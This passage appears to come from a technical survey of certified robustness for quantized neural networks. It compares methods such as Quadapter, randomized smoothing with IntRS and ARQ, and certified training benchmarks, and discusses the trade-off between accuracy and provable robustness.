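*Certified Quantization Strategy Synthesis for Neural Networks*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, presents Quadapter, a tool that chooses bit-widths to preserve a specific property that the full-precision network satisfies. The first pass works backwards from the output and finds, for each layer, a set of values from which the rest of the original network is certain to produce an acceptable output. The second pass works forwards and gives each layer the fewest bits that keep all its possible values inside that layer's set. If no bit-width works for some layer, Quadapter returns "unknown".

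Suppose a network has one input x between 0.4 and 0.6, its hidden neuron computes h = 1.6x, and its output 1 − h must stay positive. Any h below 1 is safe, but Quadapter describes the safe set as all values within some distance of the value the original network computes for the same input. The original network reaches h = 0.96 at x = 0.6, so the distance must be just under 0.04.

| Fractional bits | Rounded weight | Value of h at x = 0.6 | Distance from 0.96 |
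|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 1.625 | 0.975 | 0.015 |

Quadapter would choose three fractional bits. One would be enough, since the resulting 0.9 is safely below 1, but Quadapter rejects it because 0.9 is too far from the original value, even though the difference is in the harmless direction. In a further experiment, slightly enlarging the sets for the hidden layers gave much smaller bit-widths without giving up soundness, possibly by reducing this kind of waste.

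The experiments used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks with two to six hidden layers of 100 to 512 neurons. The properties were local robustness and the absence of backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a network predict a class chosen by the attacker. The quantized networks generally lost little accuracy.

Each run of Quadapter preserves one property over one input region, so separate runs for robustness around two images may give different bit-widths. Combining them by taking the larger width for each layer would be unsafe, because the 2020 study of bit-widths showed that extra bits can break a property. The forward pass would have to check every candidate against the safe sets for both images. Quadapter also rounds only weights and biases, so its proofs don't cover the rounding of activations, and the CACTUS certificates probably don't either.

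### Guarantees from random noise

CEG4N and Quadapter depend on verifiers that analyse the inside of the network, which limits them to fairly small ones. Randomized smoothing, the vote over noisy copies of the input that IntRS uses, avoids this analysis. If the noise is Gaussian and the network assigns a noisy copy to some class with a probability of at least p, where p is more than 1/2, the voting classifier g returns that class for every input within a Euclidean distance of

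R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. R is called the certified radius. With σ = 0.5, a probability of 0.6 gives a radius of 0.13, 0.9 gives 0.64 and 0.99 gives 1.16.

The Euclidean distance adds up the changes to all pixels, so these radii look larger than they are. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If an attacker changes them all equally, a radius of 0.64, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1, allows each value to change by about three brightness levels.

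The formula is a theorem, but nobody can compute p exactly for a large network. A program instead estimates a lower bound on p from a sample of noisy copies, and the sample may be unrepresentative. *ARQ* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) allows a 0.1% chance of an incorrect bound in its final tests, so up to one certificate in a thousand may be false on average. Large radii also need large samples. If 1,000 out of 1,000 copies agree at σ = 0.5, the provable radius at this confidence level is 1.23, and a million unanimous copies raise it only to about 2.2.

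Sampling has the advantage of treating a quantized network as a black box, so running the samples in the device's exact arithmetic accounts for all rounding and clamping. IntRS performs the smoothing itself in integer arithmetic. *Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks* reports that IntRS was four to five times faster than floating-point smoothing on ordinary processors and mobile devices, with comparable accuracy on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and Caltech-101.

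The guarantee covers only the voting classifier g, so a device that runs the quantized network once per image has no certificate. Voting can also cancel the savings from quantization. If the quantized network needs 1.5% of the original's operations, a vote over 100 copies takes 50% more operations than a single pass through the original.

### ARQ's search for a larger radius

ARQ uses the certified radius to choose bit-widths. In each round, a reinforcement-learning agent goes through the network and picks one width for each layer's weights and another for its activations. If the resulting network exceeds a limit on computation, ARQ lowers the widths layer by layer until it fits. ARQ then fine-tunes the quantized network briefly on noisy images and estimates its average certified radius on 500 images. The agent's reward is the difference between this radius and the original network's.

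The radius is a better reward than accuracy on noisy images because it grows faster as p approaches 1. At σ = 0.5, raising p from 0.60 to 0.61 adds 0.013 to the radius, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.136, but accuracy increases equally in both cases. On CIFAR-10, rewarding the radius gave an average of 0.530, while rewarding accuracy on noisy validation images gave 0.518.

ARQ reuses part of the original network's certification for each quantized candidate, which made the search 1.32 times faster. The search still took 2.8 hours for ResNet-20, a small network for CIFAR-10, and 72 hours for the much larger ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

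The next table gives average certified radius / the voting classifier's clean accuracy in per cent, at σ = 0.5. All the quantized networks in a row use about the same number of bit operations, between 0.8% and 1.5% of the original's. HAQ and HAWQ-V3 also choose a width for each layer, while PACT uses the same width nearly everywhere.

| Network, dataset | Original | ARQ | Best other search | PACT |
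|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.539 / 68.2 | 0.530 / 67.2 | 0.518 / 66.4 (HAQ) | 0.508 / 65.8 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.743 / 62.4 | 0.724 / 61.2 | 0.716 / 60.8 (HAWQ-V3) | 0.715 / 61.0 |
| MobileNetV2, ImageNet | 0.668 / 57.0 | 0.576 / 54.0 | 0.573 / 53.4 (HAQ) | 0.564 / 52.4 |

ARQ has the largest radius among the quantized networks in every row, but its lead on ImageNet is small. Each ImageNet result apparently comes from one search and is measured on 500 images, so a difference of 0.2 points in accuracy is a single image. MobileNetV2, which was designed for phones, loses 14% of its average radius, far more than the other two networks.

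Yang and colleagues also tested a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10. ARQ reached an average radius of 0.388, compared with 0.369 for four-bit PACT and 0.406 for the original network. On ResNet-20 with an eight-bit budget, ARQ's certified accuracy was 0.2 to 1.0 points above the original network's at the radii tested, while IntRS's was up to 4.0 points below it.

ARQ still fine-tunes its final networks for ten epochs. On CIFAR-10, extending this to 90 epochs raised ARQ's average radius from 0.530 to 0.545 and PACT's from 0.508 to 0.524. Longer fine-tuning therefore improved on PACT's 0.508 nearly as much as ARQ's search did. ARQ's 0.545 also exceeds the original network's 0.539, but the original does not seem to have received the extra training.

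### When the margin is too small

Choosing bit-widths is enough when the original network satisfies the property with a margin well above the error bounds. This is most likely for shallow networks and small input regions, where QEBVerif's intervals are narrow. If the margin is only slightly too small, a developer can add bits, split the region, or run an exact verifier on the integer network. None of these steps helps if the original network violates the property, and most of the ACAS Xu networks violate φ2.

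Another response is to accept a weaker guarantee. Li, Song and Li (2026) argue in *SimCert* that worst-case limits can reject a useful compressed network over a few very rare inputs. Their method certifies that the error stays within a limit for at least a given share of the inputs in a region. Combined with a margin proof, this would show that most inputs in the region are safe, but an attacker could look for the others.

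The certified share can also be far too low. In one example from Li and colleagues, the input x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the error lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40, and the limit is 0.5 in either direction. Their method guarantees that 23.6% of input values are safe, compared with 13.9% for an earlier method. Comparing the two bounds with the limit directly shows that at least 77.8% are safe, because the lower bound stays above −0.5 whenever x is greater than −0.556 and the upper bound never reaches 0.5. This direct calculation is much harder with hundreds of input variables.

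Otherwise the network needs more training to increase the margin relative to the errors. Making its scores larger will not help, because multiplying the last layer's weights and their quantization step by 10 turns a margin of 0.8 into 8 but also turns errors of 0.5 into 5. CACTUS trains for a larger relative margin under changes to the weights, and QA-IBP also covers the rounding and clamping of activations.

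## How much accuracy the guarantees cost

The published methods differ so much in property, dataset and type of proof that most of their accuracy figures can't be ranked against each other. The table gives each method's result on the hardest dataset its developers tried. A dash means they did not report the figure.

| Method | Bits | Property | Guarantee | Hardest dataset | Clean / certified (%) | Feedback to training | Training cost |
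|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ternary networks for SAT | 1, or zero weight | Any | Exact proof | MNIST with backgrounds | 80.0 / – | None (penalties only) | – |
| EEV | 1, or zero weight | Robustness | Exact proof | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.00 / 22.55 | Late counterexamples | – |
| QA-IBP | 8 | Robustness | Exact proof | CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 30.0 / 22.4 | Integer bounds | 5 million steps |
| CACTUS | 8 (weights) | Robustness | Proof, probably for rounded weights only | Tiny ImageNet, 4/255 | 30.78 / 17.34 | Bounds under changed weights | 365 minutes on CIFAR-10 |
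| DL2 | Full precision | Logical rules | None | CIFAR-100 | 47.40 / – | Violations from a gradient search | About 10 times longer per epoch |
| ART | Full precision | Rules on outputs | Proof in real arithmetic | ACAS Xu | 96.10 / all 36 unsafe networks | Bounds on split regions | 69 seconds per network |
| Counterexample retraining | Full precision | Rules on outputs | Proof in real arithmetic | HorizontalCAS | 1.29 points lost / all 40 networks | Counterexamples | Seconds per round |
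| Quadapter | Chosen per layer | Robustness, no backdoors | Proof for rounded weights and biases | Fashion-MNIST | Little loss / – | Bit-widths | No retraining |
| ARQ | Chosen per layer | Euclidean robustness | Statistical, for a vote | ImageNet | 61.2 / average radius 0.724 | Certified radius | 72-hour search |

Only EEV, QA-IBP and CACTUS are similar enough to compare, because all three have CIFAR-10 results for the same kind of attack, but their setups still differ greatly. At a perturbation size of 8/255, CACTUS certifies 28.81% of images and EEV certifies 22.55%, but the CACTUS network has about seven times as many weights, and EEV's proof covers all of its network's arithmetic. The only comparison of CACTUS and QA-IBP on the same architecture uses a reproduction of QA-IBP.

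In the ART and HorizontalCAS rows, accuracy means agreement with an earlier network or table, so some outputs counted as errors may correct mistakes in that network or table. ARQ's Euclidean radius can't be converted into a share of images certified at 8/255.

Rounding, the robustness requirement itself, loose bounds that restrict the weights more than necessary, and gradients that vanish when bounds are clamped can all lower a certified quantized network's accuracy. Experiments on full-precision networks help separate the effect of the robustness requirement from that of loose bounds.

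### Robust networks and provably robust networks

*CTBENCH* trained the same seven-layer network, CNN7, in three ways, and the next table shows the results in per cent. The adversarial training results are for EDAC, a stronger method related to PGD training. The certified training results are for the method with the highest certified accuracy in each setting, which is MTL-IBP on the colour datasets and TAPS on MNIST. TAPS computes interval bounds for the first part of the network and runs a gradient attack on the rest.

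| Dataset, radius | Ordinary: clean | Adversarial: clean / attack fails | Certified: clean / attack fails / certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.50 | 99.58 / 98.95 | 99.16 / 98.58 / 98.52 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.50 | 99.51 / 95.02 | 98.56 / 94.66 / 93.95 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27 | 89.18 / 72.42 | 78.82 / 67.69 / 64.41 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27 | 78.95 / 42.48 | 54.28 / 36.02 / 35.41 |
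| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96 | 46.79 / 33.16 | 35.97 / 28.49 / 27.73 |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 2.1 points, and certified training lowers it by a further 10.4. The corresponding drops are 12.3 and 24.7 points at 8/255, and 1.2 and 10.8 points on Tiny ImageNet. On these datasets, at least two thirds of the lost clean accuracy comes from making robustness provable.

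This split probably overstates the accuracy lost by requiring a proof. Given 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier certified none of the first ten images for any adversarially trained network, so some of those networks' apparent robustness may not be real. For the certified networks, the true robust accuracy is known to within 3.3 points in every row.

Clean accuracy also doesn't measure how well networks handle corrupted inputs, which certified training may improve. Certified training usually gave better results than ordinary training on digits with 15 kinds of corruption that none of the networks had seen in training, although it failed on changes in brightness.

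### How loose bounds restrict the weights

Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives exact bounds for some networks, and training on its bounds pushes the weights towards such networks. For two linear layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂ and an input box of radius r, the true output radius is |W₂W₁|r, while IBP computes |W₂||W₁|r. These are equal only if no contributions cancel when the matrices are multiplied. For example, a network that adds x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ has a true radius of 2r but an IBP radius of 4r, because x₂ cancels. A network trained to keep its IBP radius small has to avoid such cancellations or shrink the weights involved, even though the cancellations do no harm.

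*CTBENCH* measures this effect by the ratio of the true radius to the IBP radius, computed on a linear approximation of the network around each input. The ratio would be 0.5 in the example. At the smaller radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10, methods with lower ratios always had higher certified accuracy, and the best networks had ratios close to zero. Relaxing the pressure on the weights therefore improves certified accuracy at small radii, as long as a stronger verifier completes the proofs. This relationship does not hold at the larger radii, where networks with similar ratios had very different certified accuracies.

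Certified training also makes networks less flexible. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, networks trained with IBP had about a third as many neurons that switch on or off near an image as networks trained with EDAC. This leaves fewer cases for branch and bound to check, but it also limits how the network can respond to its input. On CIFAR-10 at the larger radius, every certified method kept only a small share of neurons active.

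### Why tighter bounds have not solved the problem

Training on tighter bounds should restrict the weights less. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained one MNIST network with five kinds of bounds and tested it at a radius of 0.3. To measure tightness, they plotted certified images against radius for a separate network with ordinary training and took the area under the curve.

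| Bounds used in training | Tightness | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8 |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7 |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4 |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2 |

The loosest bounds gave the best network. Jovanović and colleagues also prove that a perfect optimizer would never do better with looser bounds than with bounds that are always tighter. The weights that certify the most images under the looser bounds certify at least those images under the tighter ones, so the best weights for the tighter bounds must certify at least as many. hBox is provably tighter than IBP but gave a result 3.1 points lower, so training must have missed better weights.

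They trace the problem to two properties of the loss, discontinuity and sensitivity. For a ReLU whose input lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, CROWN uses 0 as the lower bound if −l ≥ u, and otherwise uses the input itself. An input range of [−1, 0.99] therefore gives a lower bound of 0, while [−0.99, 1] gives −0.99. A tiny change in the weights can cause this jump, and the gradient before the jump does not reflect it. The bounds are also sensitive, meaning that they depend on the weights in a strongly non-linear way. IBP has neither problem. Attempts to repair one property of the tighter bounds often damaged another.

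Integer networks add another source of discontinuity because their bounds jump at every rounding step. The straight-through estimator ignores these jumps when computing gradients but does not remove them.

### How much depends on tuning

Some of the apparent loss of accuracy from certified training has come from poor tuning and programming errors. *CTBENCH* found that several existing programs updated their batch-normalization statistics between computing the clean loss and the robust loss, so the two losses were computed on slightly different networks. Correcting such errors and tuning the settings raised plain IBP's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 from a published 52.85% to 55.99%.

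Later tuning mattered even more on Tiny ImageNet. SABR certified 20.96% of images in *CTBENCH* and 28.86% in the 2026 comparison by Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, while its clean accuracy rose from 30.58% to 40.61%. A better verifier can't explain the increase, because it could have certified at most 21.16% of images for the earlier network. Attacks succeeded on the rest. Kaulen and colleagues chose their settings on the test set, which inflates their results, but probably by less than eight points.

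The best certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 are nearly the same in the two studies. At 2/255 they are 64.41% in the first and 64.54% in the second, and at 8/255 both are about 35.4%. Nobody has tuned the quantized methods as carefully as the methods in these studies, so a difference of a few percentage points between two quantized methods is weak evidence that one is better.

### Rounding and clamping

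Rounding seems to reduce accuracy only slightly when networks are trained to tolerate it. The six-bit digit classifier that Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner trained with simulated rounding lost 0.09 points of clean accuracy. Xu and Singh tested the same CACTUS weights before and after rounding to eight bits, which isolates the effect of rounding the weights. On Tiny ImageNet, rounding lowered clean accuracy by 1.0 point and certified accuracy by 0.9. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it lowered them by 1.9 and 3.8 points. The CACTUS figures exclude any accuracy lost by rounding activations or by training the network to tolerate rounding.

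Existing experiments on binarized networks don't separate the causes of lost accuracy. Jia and Rinard compared their networks with real-valued ones of the same architecture, but the two groups also differ in training method, sparsity and the penalty on high thresholds. Small design choices also affect accuracy. Even without robust training, removing batch normalization from the last layer of the small CIFAR-10 network lowered its accuracy from 55.22% to 52.04%.

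Lechner and colleagues blame clamping for QA-IBP's failure on CIFAR-10, based on what they saw inside the networks, but they report no experiment that removes it. On CNN7, before the networks were rounded to integers, Xu and Singh's reproduction of QA-IBP did slightly better at 2/255 than plain IBP did in *CTBENCH*, with a clean / certified accuracy of 71.25 / 58.26 against 67.49 / 55.99. At 8/255 it did far worse, with 36.78 / 22.53 against 48.51 / 35.28. Clamping could explain the difference, because larger boxes hit the clamp more often, but not if the reproduction left activations unclamped. Poor tuning at the larger radius could also explain it.

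Training the same integer network twice, once with the upper end of each interval left unclamped, could show whether the clamp or loose bounds lowered accuracy. The two causes are otherwise hard to separate because loose bounds push the intervals into the clamp. The unclamped bounds would still be sound, because an unclamped upper bound is never below the clamped one, and they would keep their gradient. If accuracy recovered in the unclamped run, the clamp was responsible; otherwise, the bounds were too loose.

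### What approximation theorems allow

None of these losses comes from a limit on what networks can represent. Earlier work proved that for any continuous function on a bounded region, some real-valued network approximates the function as closely as desired, and its interval bounds approximate the function's true range on every box just as closely, though not always exactly.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, prove a stronger result for networks that compute in floating point. For any function f on inputs between −1 and 1, there is a network ν whose interval bounds on every box B are exactly

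[ min f̂(B), max f̂(B) ]

where f̂ is f rounded to floating-point numbers. The theorem covers common activation functions such as ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, and all the standard formats from 16 bits up. For ReLU it also holds for two 8-bit floating-point formats. It follows that if any robust classifier exists for a set of inputs, some floating-point network makes the same predictions on them, and interval bounds alone prove it robust there.

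The real-valued proofs do not carry over directly to floating-point arithmetic. One proof uses the formula ((x + y) − |x − y|)/2 to compute the smaller of x and y. In 32-bit arithmetic with x = 1 and y = 2⁻³⁰, adding or subtracting y leaves x unchanged, so the result is 0 instead of 2⁻³⁰. But rounding also adds expressive power. Adding 2²³ to a number between 0 and 1 and then subtracting it gives 0 for 0.4 and 1 for 0.6. These two operations produce a step function, which is impossible with real-valued addition alone. This is why the theorem holds even for networks without a non-linear activation function.

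Hwang and colleagues do not consider integer networks, and QA-IBP's existence theorem covers only single-integer inputs. Still, a short construction shows that provable robustness on a fixed set of images is easy with integers. The network has one detector neuron for each of MNIST's 60,000 training images, which outputs 1 if every input pixel is within ε of the corresponding pixel in that image and 0 otherwise. Each detector needs 1,568 checks, one for the lower limit and one for the upper limit of each of the 784 pixels. Each class's score is the number of its detectors that output 1.

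Everywhere in the region around a training image, all the checks in that image's detector pass, so IBP bounds the detector's output by [1, 1]. If regions with different labels never overlap, each detector for another class has at least one check that fails everywhere in the region, so IBP bounds its output by [0, 0]. The bounds therefore prove robustness at every training image. The detectors have about 94 million connections, which would easily fit on a modern GPU. But a new handwritten digit will almost always lie outside every region, so all the class scores will be 0 and the network's prediction will be no better than chance.

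An existence theorem avoids this problem by assuming a function f that already gives the right answers on new images. Training has to find such a function from examples, and also find weights for which the bounds are tight. Jovanović and colleagues show that gradient descent can miss such weights even when they are known to exist. Hwang and colleagues contrast their theorem with practice, where ordinary networks exceed 99% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the best provably robust ones reach less than 63%.

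### Is the trade-off inherent?

The trade-off between accuracy and robustness may be inherent in the data. Suppose two classes differ in one strong clue and 100 independent weak ones. The strong clue is 1 or −1 and indicates the right class 95% of the time. Each weak clue averages 0.2 for one class and −0.2 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Adding up the weak clues gives the right class 97.7% of the time, so an accurate classifier will use them. But an attacker who can shift every clue by 0.2 can make the weak ones average 0 for both classes, and no classifier can then be right more than 95% of the time. This example is based on a construction in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), which Lechner and colleagues cite.

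The approximation theorems do not contradict this argument, because they assume that a robust classifier exists. In the example, no robust classifier is more than 95% accurate. Whether photographs resemble the example is an empirical question.

Some evidence suggests that certain images are hard for every method. *CTBENCH* compared six certified MNIST networks at a radius of 0.3, and all six failed to certify the same 452 of the 10,000 test images. If their failures were independent, there would be practically no such images. However, all six methods train on interval bounds in some form, so the shared failures may come from the training rather than the images.

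The other position is that most of the accuracy loss comes from current methods. On MNIST at radius 0.1, certified training loses only a third of a point of clean accuracy, so the trade-off is not universal. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training loses about two points or less, and the large gains from tuning suggest that certified training could still improve a lot. This position seems stronger for small radii. At 8/255, even adversarial training loses 12 points, and the resulting networks resist attacks on fewer than half of the images. We can't tell from the existing experiments how much of that is unavoidable.

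A system can also trade accuracy for robustness by rejecting some inputs. Jia and Rinard combined two binarized MNIST networks and rejected any image that the networks classified differently. At a radius of 0.3, attacks succeeded on 17.21% of images, compared with 22.41% for the better network alone, while clean accuracy fell from 96.36% to 93.32%. The SAT solver took an average of 0.003 seconds per image to check this combined property.

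### Size compared with deployed networks

The certified networks are poorly sized for real devices. CNN7 has about 17.2 million weights on CIFAR-10. At eight bits each, they take up 17 megabytes, far more than the few hundred kilobytes of memory on a typical microcontroller. EEV's larger network has about 2.5 million weights, roughly 90% of them zero. It would need about 620 kilobytes at two bits per weight, and a sparse format could reduce this. An ACAS Xu network has only 13,000 weights, so all 45 would take up about 0.6 megabytes at eight bits. Collision avoidance is the only task in the table for which the verified networks are the full size used in the intended system, but those proofs cover only the full-precision versions.

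At the other extreme are large language models. Xu and Singh cite earlier work that ran one with 175 billion parameters using eight-bit matrix multiplication, with no loss in how well it predicted text. That model is about 10,000 times the size of CNN7, and every network in the table is less than a thousandth of its size.
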